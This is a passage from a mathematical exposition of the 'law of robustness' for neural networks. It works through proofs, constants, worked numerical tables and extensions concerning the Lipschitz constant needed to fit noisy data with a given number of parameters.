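By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) − m is typically no larger than about L·√(c/d), and zᵢ is typically about σ. Each term is thus at most around σL·√(c/d) in size. The terms are independent and average zero, so their mean over n examples is smaller by a factor of √n, at most around σL·√(c/(nd)). To reach ε/8, it has to be (ε/8)·√(nd/c)/(σL) times that size. For Gaussian-type tails, the probability of this is about

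exp(−ε²nd / (C′·cσ²L²)),

with another absolute constant C′. Both the factor nd/L² and the ratio ε/σ in the theorem come from this exponent.

A rigorous proof of this estimate must allow for zᵢ to depend on xᵢ. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) works through the step with explicit constants. Given the input, the noise z averages zero and never exceeds 2 in size. Hoeffding's lemma therefore bounds the average of exp(λzA) over the noise by exp(2λ²A²), where A is the fluctuation f(x) − m and λ is any number. Isoperimetry makes A² unlikely to be much larger than v = cL²/d, so averaging over the inputs too gives at most exp(22λ²v). Multiplying this bound over the n independent examples and choosing the best λ shows that the sum of the terms zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − m) reaches a value s with probability at most exp(−s²/(88nv)). For s = nε/8 this is exp(−ε²nd/(5,632·cL²)).

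That bound doesn't contain σ, because it allows for noise as large as 2 at every example. Bubeck and Sellke recover σ with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

(1/n)·Σᵢ zᵢ·(f(xᵢ) − m) ≤ √((1/n)·Σᵢ zᵢ²) · √((1/n)·Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − m)²).

The first root is very likely at most √2·σ, so the second must be at least of order ε/σ for the product to reach ε/8. Because d is assumed to be large, the typical fluctuation L·√(c/d) is smaller than this. Even a function whose fluctuations lined up perfectly with the noise would therefore fail to fit unless it varied far more at the training inputs than elsewhere, and the probability of that is exponentially small in ε²nd/(cσ²L²).

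### From one function to a continuous family

For a finite family of N functions with Lipschitz constants of at most L, a union bound gives

P(some f fits below the noise level by ε) ≤ 4·exp(−nε²/512) + 2N·exp(−ε²nd / (10⁴·cL²)).

Only the last term grows with N, since the other events depend only on the data. For a mixture of k distributions, the proof subtracts the average of f within each component instead of the overall average. The noise then has to average out within each component, so the theorem requires more examples when k is large.

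A neural network has a continuum of parameter settings, so a union bound over all of them is useless. A covering net gets around this. Consider the settings w for which f_w has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and choose finitely many of them so that every such setting lies within η = ε/(8J) of a chosen one. By the assumption on J, the corresponding functions differ by at most ε/8 at every input. If f has a training error of at most σ² − ε, then its neighbour f′ in the net has an error of at most σ² − ε/2, because at each example

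|(f′ − y)² − (f − y)²| = |f′ − f| · |f′ + f − 2y| ≤ (ε/8)·4 = ε/2.

So if no function in the net fits the data to ε/2 below the noise level, no smooth function in the family fits it to ε below. The functions in the net must also have Lipschitz constants of at most L, because isoperimetry gives only weak bounds for steep functions, and a function can be steep even if it is close to a smooth one at every input.

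To bound the size of the net, choose its members one at a time, each more than η away from all the earlier ones, until no more will fit. Balls of radius η/2 around the chosen settings don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius W + η/2. In p dimensions, volume grows with the p-th power of the radius, so the number of settings is at most

((W + η/2) / (η/2))ᵖ = (1 + 16WJ/ε)ᵖ.

The parameter count p enters the theorem through the logarithm of this number, which is p times another logarithm. (Bubeck and Sellke have 60 instead of 16.) Substituting the size of the net for N and solving for L completes the proof.

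The same method gives a version of the classical count. Even if f has no useful bound on its slope, clipping keeps its values between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that it correlates with the noise is exponentially small in nε². Shmalo includes this in the finite-family bound by replacing d/L² with the larger of 1 and d/L², up to constants. A union bound then shows that fitting below the noise level by a fixed margin takes a log N of order n, however steep the functions are. For smooth functions, isoperimetry raises the exponent by a factor of d/L², which raises the required log N from order n to order nd/L².

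### A construction that nearly matches the bound

The function made of cones shows that about nd parameters are also enough. It takes n(d + 1) numbers to specify, and its Lipschitz constant is 2 if all the inputs are at least 1 apart. So on random data, the theorem can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors when L is constant.

To use fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto D dimensions, as Bubeck and Sellke do with their smooth bumps. The cones then need only n(D + 1) numbers, and their slope is of order √(nd/p). As D increases to d, this construction covers the whole trade-off between the number of parameters and smoothness.

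The projection dimension D cannot be too small, because the cones would overlap if two projected inputs landed much closer together than usual. For a given pair, the probability of this is exponentially small in D, but there are about n²/2 pairs. So D must be at least of order log n, and the construction works with about n·log n parameters or more.

### An example with 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions

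The table uses n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the dimensions of the CIFAR-10 training set, but with Gaussian inputs (so c = 1) and coin-toss labels (so σ² = 1). This makes nd 153.6 million. The √(nd/p) column gives the rate without constants or logarithms. The next column gives the Lipschitz constant of the cone construction, with cones narrow enough to avoid overlap with 99% probability. The last two columns give lower bounds on L. The first bound comes from the coin-toss argument and holds for any model with p parameters of 32 bits each, and the second comes from the general theorem.

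| Parameters p | √(nd/p) | Cones achieve | Coin-toss argument guarantees | General theorem guarantees at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | – | 8.2 | 0.055 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 112 | 1.9 | 0.012 |
| 5,000,000 | 5.5 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| 20,000,000 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| 153,650,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.001 |

With 5 million or more parameters, the cones stay within a factor of three of the rate. With 1 million they do much worse, because D is only 19 and some projected inputs land very close together.

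The last column uses the constants of Peter, who restates the theorem for a single isoperimetric distribution as

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/2⁹) · √(nd/(cQ)), with Q = p·log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ),

provided that nε² ≥ 2¹²·log(16/δ). W and J are at least 1 in this version, so Q is at least p·log 48, or about 3.9p. Even in the most favourable case, an exact fit to coin-toss labels with W = J = 1, the guaranteed bound is only about a thousandth of √(nd/p).

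A bound below 1 is useless here because any fit to these data has a Lipschitz constant above 1. With these n and d, the bound exceeds 1 only if the model has fewer than about 150 parameters. If the model had as many parameters as there are examples, the inputs would need more than a million dimensions for the bound to exceed 1.

The theorem also requires a large sample. For δ = 0.01, nε² must be at least about 30,200, a condition that 50,000 coin-toss labels satisfy if the fit is exact. For the annotator who reverses one label in ten, ε can't exceed 0.36, so the theorem would apply only with at least 233,000 examples.

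Much of this weakness comes from the proof. At Peter's threshold, each function in the net fits with probability at most exp(−11Q), but the union bound needs only exp(−Q). Removing that slack would lower the constant 2⁹ = 512 to about 150 and raise the guarantee for p = n from 0.055 to 0.19. Peter does not claim that the constants are optimal. The coin-toss argument gives a much better bound because it requires a full fit, with no margin ε to divide between the steps, and because 32-bit parameters need no covering net. Its bound stays above 1 up to about 3.5 million parameters. For models with a million 32-bit parameters, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant therefore lies between about 2 and 112.

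At the sizes of real image datasets, then, the general theorem is useful for showing how the required number of parameters grows with n, d and the desired smoothness. It doesn't give a number to compare with the Lipschitz constant of a particular network.

### A necessary condition

The theorem implies that a model with too few parameters can fit noisy data only with a steep function, but it doesn't guarantee that a model with enough parameters can fit the data smoothly. For example, writing each weight of a linear model as the sum of a thousand separate parameters multiplies the parameter count by a thousand and lowers the bound on L by a factor of about 30. The model still contains the same functions, and those that fit the data are just as steep.

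Less artificial models can fail in the same way. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with fixed random hidden weights and trained output weights. By their measure of sensitivity, these models stay non-robust no matter how many parameters they have. The cone construction shows that some family with about nd parameters contains a smooth fit to random data, but a given architecture of that size may not contain one, and even if it does, training may not find it.

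The condition also applies only to models that fit below the noise level. For coin-toss labels, the best prediction on new data is 0 everywhere, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and needs no parameters.

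## How the inputs are distributed

The dimension d enters Bubeck and Sellke's proof through the isoperimetry condition, where it always appears divided by the constant c, so the effective dimension can be defined precisely as d_eff = d/c. The output of a function with Lipschitz constant L typically fluctuates by about L/√d_eff, and the lower bound on L becomes (ε/σ)·√(n·d_eff/p), up to constants and logarithms. Peter notes that the inputs don't have to be vectors, as long as there is a distance between them and the isoperimetry condition holds for some d_eff.

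A large number of pixels doesn't guarantee a large effective dimension. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line segment of length 2 in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The position along the segment is a function with L = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so it doesn't concentrate around its mean, and d_eff is of order 1.

For Gaussian inputs, d_eff is 1 divided by the largest variance in any direction. If the inputs have a total variance of 1, spread equally over d directions, d_eff is d. If the direction with the most variance carries a fifth of the total, d_eff is 5, however many pixels the inputs have.

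The process that generates the inputs can also give a lower bound on the effective dimension, d_eff. Let x = G(u), where u is a Gaussian vector with s coordinates, each of variance 1/s, and G stretches distances by a factor of at most L₀. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then f(G(u)) has Lipschitz constant at most L₀·L as a function of u, so d_eff is at least s/L₀², regardless of how many coordinates x has.

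### Mixtures

Data with several classes usually violate isoperimetry. For example, if two tight clusters are a distance of 2 apart, a function with L = 1 can be close to 1 on one cluster and close to −1 on the other. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow mixtures of k distributions and require concentration only within each component.

The number of components, k, has to be limited. If the components are far apart, a smooth function can take a different constant value on each one and use these k values to match some of the noise. With n/k examples in each component, the average noise in a component is about σ·√(k/n), so the function's overall correlation with the noise can be roughly that large. This correlation is negligible only if k is much smaller than nε².

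This is why the theorem of Bubeck and Sellke requires n·ε² ≥ 10⁴·k·log(8k/δ). For an exact fit to coin-toss labels (ε = 1) with δ = 0.01, the condition requires about 900,000 examples for ten components and about 136 million for a thousand. Smaller constants would probably suffice, but the theorem needs some limit on k relative to n. Any distribution on k separate points is a mixture of k single points, each of which satisfies isoperimetry with c = 0. Without a limit, the theorem would imply that no function with a finite Lipschitz constant can fit noisy labels on such data. But when k is much larger than n, most examples share their point with no other example, and a smooth function can fit them.

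Treating the inputs as a mixture can also undo the effect of a dominant direction. The Gaussian inputs with a fifth of their variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly can be divided into slices perpendicular to that direction, each 1/√d thick. Within a slice, f can change by at most L/√d along the dominant direction, so each slice has an effective dimension of order d. For d = 3,072, this takes about 200 slices. The distribution therefore has d_eff = 5 as a whole but around 3,000 as a mixture, and the higher figure applies if the training set is large enough.

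The theorem uses the constant c of the worst component. In a companion paper, Peter replaces it with a weighted average over the components and extends the law to inputs drawn from a stationary Markov chain instead of independently.

### Curved surfaces and small spheres

Many researchers believe that natural images lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can hold with the dimension s of the surface in place of d. They use a theorem of Gromov, which implies that inputs spread evenly over the surface have an effective dimension of order s if its Ricci curvature is at least of order s everywhere. The Ricci curvature in a given direction is the sum of the curvatures of s − 1 two-dimensional sections containing that direction. On a sphere of radius 1, each section has curvature 1, so the Ricci curvature is s − 1. Positive curvature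 makes shortest paths that leave a region bend towards each other, which leaves little room far from the region.

Positive curvature is sufficient for isoperimetry but not necessary. A cube is flat, but the uniform distribution on a cube of diameter 1 satisfies isoperimetry with a constant c that does not depend on d. However, a flat box with one side of length 1 and s − 1 sides of length 1/√s has an effective dimension of order 1, because position along the long side varies too much. The dimension of the surface therefore does not determine the effective dimension.

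The effective dimension also depends on the scale of the inputs. On a sphere of radius r, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies only as much as a function with constant rL would on the unit sphere. The effective dimension is therefore of order d/r², or 100d when r = 1/10. Shrinking the whole data set only changes the units, but in a mixture the difference can be real, because the components may be small compared with the distances between them. For this reason, Bubeck and Sellke expect the scale of the components to matter for real data.

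Random points on the same small sphere are about 1.4·r apart, so if two of them have opposite labels, L is at least about 1.4/r. For r = 1/10 that is 14, however large the model. An effective dimension of d/r² therefore does not mean that nd/r² parameters would give a fit with L near 1. About nd parameters are enough to fit the data with L of order 1/r, by placing a narrow cone on each training point, and more parameters can't improve on this order.

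### Arbitrary inputs in a ball

Zhang, Wu and Huang (2022) drop isoperimetry in *How Many Data Are Needed for Robust Learning?* and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. They prove two lower bounds, the first of which appears in the 2023 revision, *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry*.

The first bound keeps Bubeck and Sellke's proof and changes one step. Two inputs in the ball are at most 2 apart, so f can't vary by more than 2L. A standard inequality for bounded variables then gives

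P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t² / (8L²)),

which is isoperimetry with d_eff = 1/4. The remaining steps go through as before and lead to

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/32) · √( n / (p·log(36WJ/ε) + log(2/δ)) ),

or roughly ε·√(n/p). The factor d has gone, so in the original theorem it came entirely from isoperimetry.

The new bound is also too weak to show that any fit is steep. The proof can assume that f takes values between −1 and 1, and this alone gives 2·exp(−t²/2). For L above 1/2, that is the stronger of the two inequalities, so the smoothness of f no longer helps. Peter proves that any fit at least ε below the noise level requires Q > nε²/1,024, where Q = p·log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ) is nearly the same as the denominator in the bound. So whenever such a fit exists, the bound is at most about 1, and any exact fit to labels of ±1 in the unit ball already has L ≥ 1.

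Zhang, Wu and Huang take the bound to suggest that p ≈ n may be enough for a smooth fit. The weaker lower bound leaves room for smaller models but doesn't show that they succeed. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem rules them out for random inputs on the unit sphere, which lies in the ball.

The suggestion is nearly right for some other inputs. Suppose the inputs lie on a unit sphere within a fixed subspace of s dimensions, where s is a sufficiently large multiple of log n. The training points are then still well separated. A model made of cones needs only s coordinates for each point, so it can fit any labels smoothly with about n·log n parameters.

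They also treat √(n/p) as the rate that Bubeck and colleagues conjectured for two-layer networks, and their theorem as settling that conjecture. But the conjectured bound is √(n/m), where m is the number of neurons. A network with m neurons has about md parameters, so √(n/p) is smaller by a factor of about √d. With n = 10,000, d = 100 and m = 400, the conjectured lower bound on L is 5, up to a constant, while √(n/p) is about 0.5. The theorem also requires a bound on the weights, while the conjecture allows arbitrary weights, which Shmalo's later proof handles.

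The same confusion undermines their claim that the bound is tight. They cite Bubeck and colleagues for a two-layer network with a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p), but in the example just given, every exact fit has a constant above 0.5.

### A bound for any number of parameters

The second bound departs much further from the original proof, because it doesn't count parameters. For d ≥ 3, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the data at least ε below the noise level has

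Lip(f) ≥ (n^(1/d) / K) · ( ε/8 − ½·√(2·log(2/δ)/n) ),

where K is at least 96. Bubeck and Sellke build a covering net for the functions that a particular model can represent, whereas Zhang, Wu and Huang cover all functions on the ball with Lipschitz constant at most L.

Such a function can be described to within η by dividing the ball into roughly (L/η)^d cells, each of width about η/L. Once the value in one cell is known, one more bit gives the value in a neighbouring cell by recording whether it is a fixed step up or down. The logarithm of the number of functions is therefore at most of order (L/η)^d. Fitting n noisy labels requires this logarithm to be at least of order n, so for a fixed η, L must be at least of order n^(1/d).

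The full proof combines nets of every accuracy to bound the Rademacher complexity of the class by K·L/n^(1/d). Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best function in the class correlates with random signs. If a function fits the data ε below the noise level, its error on new data is at least ε higher than its training error. That gap requires a Rademacher complexity of about ε/8 or more. Combining this with the upper bound and solving for L gives the theorem.

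The table gives n^(1/d) without the constants.

| Examples n | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 40 | d = 784 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 39 | 3.0 | 1.32 | 1.014 | 1.004 |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 7.9 | 1.68 | 1.027 | 1.007 |
| 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 32 | 2.37 | 1.045 | 1.011 |

At the dimensions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (the last two columns), n^(1/d) is practically 1 for any conceivable data set. With the constants included, the theorem guarantees L > 1 only if n is above 768^d, which is about 7 × 10²⁸ even for d = 10.

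An elementary argument does much better for exact fits to coin-toss labels. Among any m points in the unit ball, some two are within 2/(m^(1/d) − 1) of each other, since otherwise the balls around them would not fit. Keep removing such close pairs until half of the n training points are left. This gives about n/4 pairs, and almost certainly at least one of them has opposite labels. Therefore

L ≥ (n/2)^(1/d) − 1,

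which exceeds 1 as soon as n is above 2^(d+1). For d = 10 that is 2,048 examples, but for d = 784 it is about 10²³⁶.

Zhang, Wu and Huang show that the rate n^(1/d) is attainable when the training points are deliberately spaced evenly. When points are drawn at random from the ball, the closest two are only about n^(−2/d) apart, so an exact fit may need a slope of order n^(2/d). For n = 60,000 and d = 3, that is about 1,500 instead of 39. The lower rate is correct for a fit that only needs to get below the noise level, because it doesn't have to match the few points with very close neighbours.

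### Can more data hurt?

Zhang, Wu and Huang call the growth of n^(1/d) with n a "curse of big data". The effect is usually tiny, because doubling n^(1/d) takes 2^d times as many examples. It could become noticeable if images lie on a surface of low dimension. The only property of the inputs that the proof uses is the number of small balls needed to cover them, so for a surface of dimension s the rate should be n^(1/s). With s = 10, going from 60,000 to a billion examples raises n^(1/s) from 3.0 to 7.9. A bounded Lipschitz constant thus requires s to be at least of order log n, and the construction with n·log n parameters also starts to work at that dimension.

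More data requires a larger Lipschitz constant only if the model keeps fitting the noise. If the average label varies smoothly with the input, the function that predicts it has the same Lipschitz constant however many examples there are, and more examples make it easier to learn. In the original law, the lower bound √(nd/p) also increases with n when the model size is fixed.

Zhang, Wu and Huang also prove a lower limit on the number of examples needed. For any learning method that returns functions with L ≤ 1, there is a distribution on which the expected squared error on new data exceeds the noise level by at least 1/4 unless n is at least 4^d/2. They conclude that the number of examples has to be exponential in d, neither much more nor much less. However, the two limits hold under different conditions: the upper one for models that fit noise, on every distribution in the ball, and the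 lower one for every smooth method, on a worst-case distribution. In that worst case, the labels at distant points are unrelated, so the method has to see an example from nearly every region.

### Exponential tails and log-concave inputs

Some distributions concentrate well without having Gaussian-type tails. In November 2026 Peter extended the law to inputs that satisfy

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t·√(d/c) / L).

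Typical fluctuations are still of order L·√(c/d), but large ones are much more common. For example, suppose the coordinates of x are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails, with scale 1/√d. For d = 3,072, the function 10·x₁ reaches 1 in absolute value with probability 0.004. With Gaussian inputs, the probability was at most 4 in ten million.

The proof has to bound the chance that a function f, chosen in advance, correlates with the noise. Let m again be the average of f, let zᵢ be the noise in the i-th label, and let v = cL²/d. For exponential tails, Peter shows that the sum of the n terms zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − m) reaches a value s with probability at most

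- exp(−s²/(64nv)), if s ≤ 8n·√v;
- exp(n − s/(4√v)), for any s.

The first bound has the same form as in the Gaussian case, because moderate deviations of a sum look Gaussian even when its terms do not. Very smooth functions need larger deviations, for which only the second bound is available. At the Lipschitz constant in Peter's version of the original theorem, the second bound comes to exp(n − 8√(nQ)). A union bound over about exp(Q) functions therefore requires

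8√(nQ) − n ≥ Q,

which holds for Q between n/61 and 61n. (For smaller Q, the second bound gives exp(−n), which is enough.) As long as Q ≤ 61n, then, exponential tails give the same lower bound on L as Gaussian ones, with the same constant.

This range doesn't include smooth fits. Q is at least 3.9p, so the condition allows at most about 15 parameters per training example, where the bound on L is still of order √d. A fit with bounded L is expected to need about nd parameters, far more than the condition allows.

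For larger Q, Peter proves

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/64) · √(d/c) · n/(n + Q),

which is smaller than the usual rate by a factor of order √(n/Q). Bubeck and Sellke had already remarked that their method would give a law of this form, n√d/p, under an assumption that implies exponential tails. Setting L to a constant shows that these bounds guarantee a need for only about n·√d parameters, not nd. With d = 3,072, the guaranteed extra factor falls from about 3,000 to about 55, leaving constants aside.

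The loss does occur for some distributions. Peter's example uses Laplace coordinates and coin-toss labels, with one candidate function per coordinate. When its coordinate is large in magnitude, each function depends only on that coordinate's sign. For a given function, the chance that its coordinate is large and has the right sign at all n data points is exponentially small in n. But there are so many coordinates that some function almost certainly fits all the labels, with a Lipschitz constant far below the usual rate.

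This example has more than exp(2²⁸·n) dimensions, and Peter leaves open whether anything comparable can happen in moderate dimension. It can't when the coordinates follow a Laplace distribution. With probability at least 1 − 1/(nd)², none of the nd coordinates in a training set exceeds 3·log(nd)/√d. Restricting the distribution to inputs within that limit gives it Gaussian-type tails, with c of order log(nd). Bubeck and Sellke's theorem then applies at any model size, and its bound is weaker only by a factor of order √log(nd). For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 this factor is about 4, so a smooth fit still takes nearly nd parameters. The argument relies on independent coordinates, and the general case remains open.

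The most important distributions with exponential tails are the log-concave ones, whose density has a concave logarithm. They include Gaussian and Laplace distributions and the uniform distribution on any convex body. Applying the theorem to them requires a bound on c. The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture would help bound it, because it implies that, under a log-concave distribution, no function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a variance much larger than the largest variance of a linear function with the same constant. If the variance in every direction is at most κ/d, c would then be of order κ, independent of d.

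A 2023 result of Klartag comes close, with c of order κ·log d. The resulting lower bound on L is weaker by a factor of √log d, or about 2.8 for d = 3,072. In October 2026 two preprints, one by Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec and one by Song and Zhang, announced proofs of the full conjecture. Both rely on a criterion that Song and Zhang introduced. Peter states the law without the logarithm separately, conditional on the theorem of Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec. If the theorem holds, the effective dimension of log-concave inputs is of order 1 divided by the largest variance in any direction, as for Gaussian inputs. The condition Q ≤ 61n would remain, because it comes from the exponential tails.

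The conjecture isn't needed for some families of distributions. Peter lists explicit constants for distributions with independent log-concave coordinates and for uniform distributions on ellipsoids. A data set with several well-separated classes is not log-concave as a whole, since a log-concave density can't have two separate peaks. To cover such data, the theorem would have to be extended to mixtures of distributions with exponential tails, which Peter lists as an open problem.

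## What counts as a parameter

In the lower bound √(nd/p), the parameter count p stands in for log N, where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the family. If the parameters have ordinary size and precision, log N is p times a modest factor, so using p instead changes the bound little. If their size is unlimited, even one parameter can be enough for a smooth fit.

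A list of N functions f₁, …, f_N with values in [−1, 1] and Lipschitz constants of at most L can be turned into a family with a single parameter a. When a is a whole number k, the model computes f_k. When a lies between k and k + 1, it computes a weighted average of f_k and f_{k+1}. Every function in the family still has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If the list is long enough to approximate every function on the sphere that meets these bounds, the family contains a close fit to any data that one of those functions fits. Bubeck and Sellke point out that no trade-off between smoothness and the number of parameters alone can exist for such a family.

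Their theorem still holds because it also depends on the range of the parameters. Here a ranges over an interval of length about N, so p·log(1 + 60WJ/ε) is roughly log N even though p is 1. The quantity Q in Peter's version of the law is large for the same reason.

The coin-toss argument gives a minimum length for the single parameter a. For 50,000 Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions, log N must be at least nd/(4L²), or 9.6 million, for a family to have a reasonable chance of containing a fit with L = 2. The parameter would then need about 14 million binary digits, the same number as in 430,000 32-bit parameters.

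### A three-layer counterexample

A list of functions is not a neural network, but Bubeck and Sellke build a three-layer network with much the same ability. The inputs are n random points on the unit sphere, with n at most 2^d/100, and the labels are coin tosses. The construction goes as follows:

1. Cut the sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the d coordinates, and leave out a thin strip along each boundary. With high probability, at least three quarters of the training points lie outside the strips and have a cell to themselves.
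2. For each of the 2^(2^d) ways to label the cells with ±1, choose a function that has the right label throughout every trimmed cell. Two points in different trimmed cells are at least 1/(50·d^(3/2)) apart, so a Lipschitz constant of 100·d^(3/2) is enough.
3. Write each of these functions as a two-layer network. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem makes this possible for any continuous function, but with an activation tailored to that function.
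4. Put all the tailored activations on separate stretches of one very long activation function. A single adjustable parameter a in the last layer then selects the function that the network computes.

Some value of a matches at least three quarters of the labels. The other points add at most about 1/2 to the mean squared error, so the error is well below the noise level of 1. For d = 40 and the largest n allowed, √(nd) is about 660,000, while the Lipschitz constant is at most about 25,000. In this construction, a ranges up to 2^(2^d). A list of about n·2ⁿ randomly chosen functions would also work, and a would then need little more than one binary digit per label.

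The example has little to do with the networks people use. Its activation has no known explicit formula and changes with d. The activation encodes an enormous number of functions, and the parameter a only selects one of them. Bubeck and Sellke leave open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction. Shmalo calls two the critical depth, which is right for arbitrary activations, but the example doesn't show what a three-layer ReLU network with enormous weights could do.

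### Bounding the weights

The simplest remedy is to assume a limit on the weights. Husain and Balle tried this in the paper that they later withdrew. They consider two-layer networks in which the vector of output weights has length at most A and each neuron's weight vector has length at most B. For any such network that fits random labels closely, they derive

L ≥ (c/(AB)) · √(n/m),

with c about 0.007. If A and B are constants, this looks like the conjectured bound.

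But A and B can't both stay constant when a small network fits the data, because the total-weight argument from the partial proofs of the conjecture shows that AB must be at least of order √(n/m). Substituting this into the bound leaves only a constant, whatever the size of the network.

Their general theorem has the same weakness. It shows that L is at least a constant divided by the Rademacher complexity of the model class, and a class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity of about 1. For networks with D layers, they obtain a bound of order √n/(2B)^D, where B now limits the sum of the absolute weights into each neuron. They conclude that a smooth fit needs on the order of log n layers. But a network with fewer layers and the same limit on its weights could not fit the labels at all.

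In Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, the limit on the size of the weights can be any fixed power of n and d, which covers practically any network someone might train. But the original conjecture allows weights of any size.

### Arbitrary weights in two-layer ReLU networks

Shmalo removed the limit on the weights in July 2026 for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations. For ReLU, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network with m neurons that fits the data ε below the noise level has

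L ≥ c·ε·√( n / ((m + 1)·log(C(m + 1)nd/ε)) ),

where c and C are absolute constants. The inputs come from the uniform distribution on the sphere in at least three dimensions, and n must be at least of order log(8/δ)/ε². (Gaussian inputs also work if d is somewhat larger than log n.) Apart from the logarithm, this is the conjectured rate. In the example with n = 10,000, d = 100 and m = 400, the logarithm is about 20, which lowers the rate from 5 to about 1.1, before the unknown constant c.

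A covering net for the weights would have to be infinite here, so Shmalo covers the functions instead. He uses the fact that, once redundant weights are removed, a function's smoothness limits how large the remaining weights can be.

The proof begins by rewriting the network. A ReLU neuron a·max(w·x + b, 0) is the same function as α·max(u·x − t, 0), where u is w scaled to length 1, α = a·‖w‖ and t = −b/‖w‖. It has a kink along the hyperplane u·x = t and is linear on either side. Neurons with the same hyperplane merge into one, leaving at most an extra linear function, and a neuron whose hyperplane misses the inputs altogether is itself linear there. The network thus becomes

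f(x) = v·x + c₀ + Σⱼ αⱼ · max(uⱼ·x − tⱼ, 0),

with a different hyperplane for each j.

Kinks on different hyperplanes can't cancel. Choose a point on the j-th hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Such a point exists because each of the other hyperplanes meets the j-th one in a set of lower dimension, and finitely many such sets can't cover it. Near this point, every other neuron is linear. Moving through the point in the direction uⱼ, the slope of f is some number β before the hyperplane and β + αⱼ after it. Both slopes lie between −L and L, so

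|αⱼ| ≤ 2L.

Suppose two neurons have coefficients of 10⁶ and −10⁶. They merge and disappear if they share a hyperplane, but if their hyperplanes differ even slightly, L is at least 500,000.

This argument applies to inputs in a ball. On the sphere, the same reasoning gives |αⱼ|·√(1 − tⱼ²) ≤ 2L. So αⱼ can be large when tⱼ is close to 1, but then the neuron is active only on a tiny cap, where its output never exceeds 2L.

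The linear part is limited too. In the ball, away from the kinks, the gradient of f has length at most L, and the active neurons contribute at most 2Lm to it, so ‖v‖ is at most L(1 + 2m). The function now has a description by about md numbers, with limits that depend on L, m and d but not on the original weights. The logarithm of the size of the covering net is of order

m·d·log(C·m·d·(2 + L)/ε),

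and the proof can continue in the same way as the general theorem.

The argument uses only the rewritten function, so the number of distinct kink hyperplanes can replace m if that number is at most n. Splitting every neuron into a thousand identical copies multiplies the parameter count by a thousand but doesn't change this bound.

### The circle and smooth activations

On a circle, the bound on the coefficients fails. In two dimensions a hyperplane is a line, which meets the circle in only two points, and other neurons can have kinks at the same points. Shmalo takes four points A, B, C and D, in that order, and four neurons that are active on the arcs AD, BD, BC and AC, with signs +, −, + and −. Two neurons have a kink at each point, one of each sign, and the two kinks cancel. As B approaches A and C approaches D, the function becomes arbitrarily flat while the kinks of the individual neurons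 stay the same size. The example breaks the proof in two dimensions but isn't a counterexample to the law.

Smooth activations cause a different problem, because they have no kinks. Consider the two-neuron network

( ψ(u·x + η) − ψ(u·x) ) / η.

As η shrinks, the output weights 1/η and −1/η grow without limit. But the function approaches the derivative of ψ at u·x, and if ψ is smooth enough, the function's slope stays bounded. A small L therefore doesn't limit the size of the weights.

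Shmalo has results for very small networks that fit the data exactly, with arbitrary Lipschitz activations. A network with m neurons and an added linear function depends on x only through m + 1 projections. For fixed m, n points in m + 1 dimensions are so crowded that some pair with opposite labels lies within a distance of about n^(−1/(m+1)), so L is at least of order n^(1/(m+1)). With one neuron this is √n, the conjectured rate. A more careful count of close pairs also gives the conjectured rate for two and three neurons, if n is larger than d by at least a logarithmic factor and, for three neurons, d is at least of order log(nd). Beyond these cases, the conjecture remains open for general activations, apart from special cases such as polynomials.

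For ReLU networks, the remaining question is whether the logarithm is necessary. Shmalo shows that the logarithm no longer depends on the sample size n when n is at least of order m·d²·log(md). When m is smaller than n by at most a power of log n, removing the logarithm entirely reduces to proving one estimate of how well neurons with low thresholds can correlate with random labels.

### Depth

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies to networks of any depth, but the bound gets weaker as layers are added. Let D be the number of layers, W the largest size of a parameter, R the largest length of an input, and r the largest number of places in which one parameter appears. Changing a weight in one layer changes the input to the next, and every later layer can magnify the difference. The output therefore changes by at most J times the change in the parameters, where J = R·(Wrp)^D. The law contains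 the logarithm of J, which is proportional to D, so for a fixed margin and noise level it becomes

L ≥ √(nd/(Dp)),

up to constants and logarithms. With 50 layers, the bound is about seven times lower than √(nd/p).

The apparent advantage of extra layers over wider ones arises because the estimate of J allows every layer to magnify its input as much as its weights permit. Bubeck and Sellke can replace D by log M, where M is an upper limit on the product of the layers' spectral norms, counting any norm below 1 as 1. Fifty layers with norms of 2 give log M ≈ 35, which is hardly an improvement, while fifty layers with norms of 1.1 give log M ≈ 4.8. If M grows no faster than a power of n and d, depth affects the bound only through logarithmic factors.

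This limit is natural because M is an upper bound on L and many training methods deliberately keep M small. Depth would make a real difference only if L stayed small while M grew exponentially with the number of layers. Bubeck and Sellke know of no such network for which the weaker bound is tight.

Finite precision also limits the effect of depth. The coin-toss bound for 32-bit parameters, ½·√(nd/(22p)), holds for any number of layers.

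Depth matters in the general theorem because extra layers can replace large weights. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows how to convert a network whose largest weight is C into one with weights of at most 2. The conversion multiplies the number of layers by about log C. A limit on individual weights therefore restricts a deep network much less than a shallow one.

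### Memorizing n labels with √n parameters

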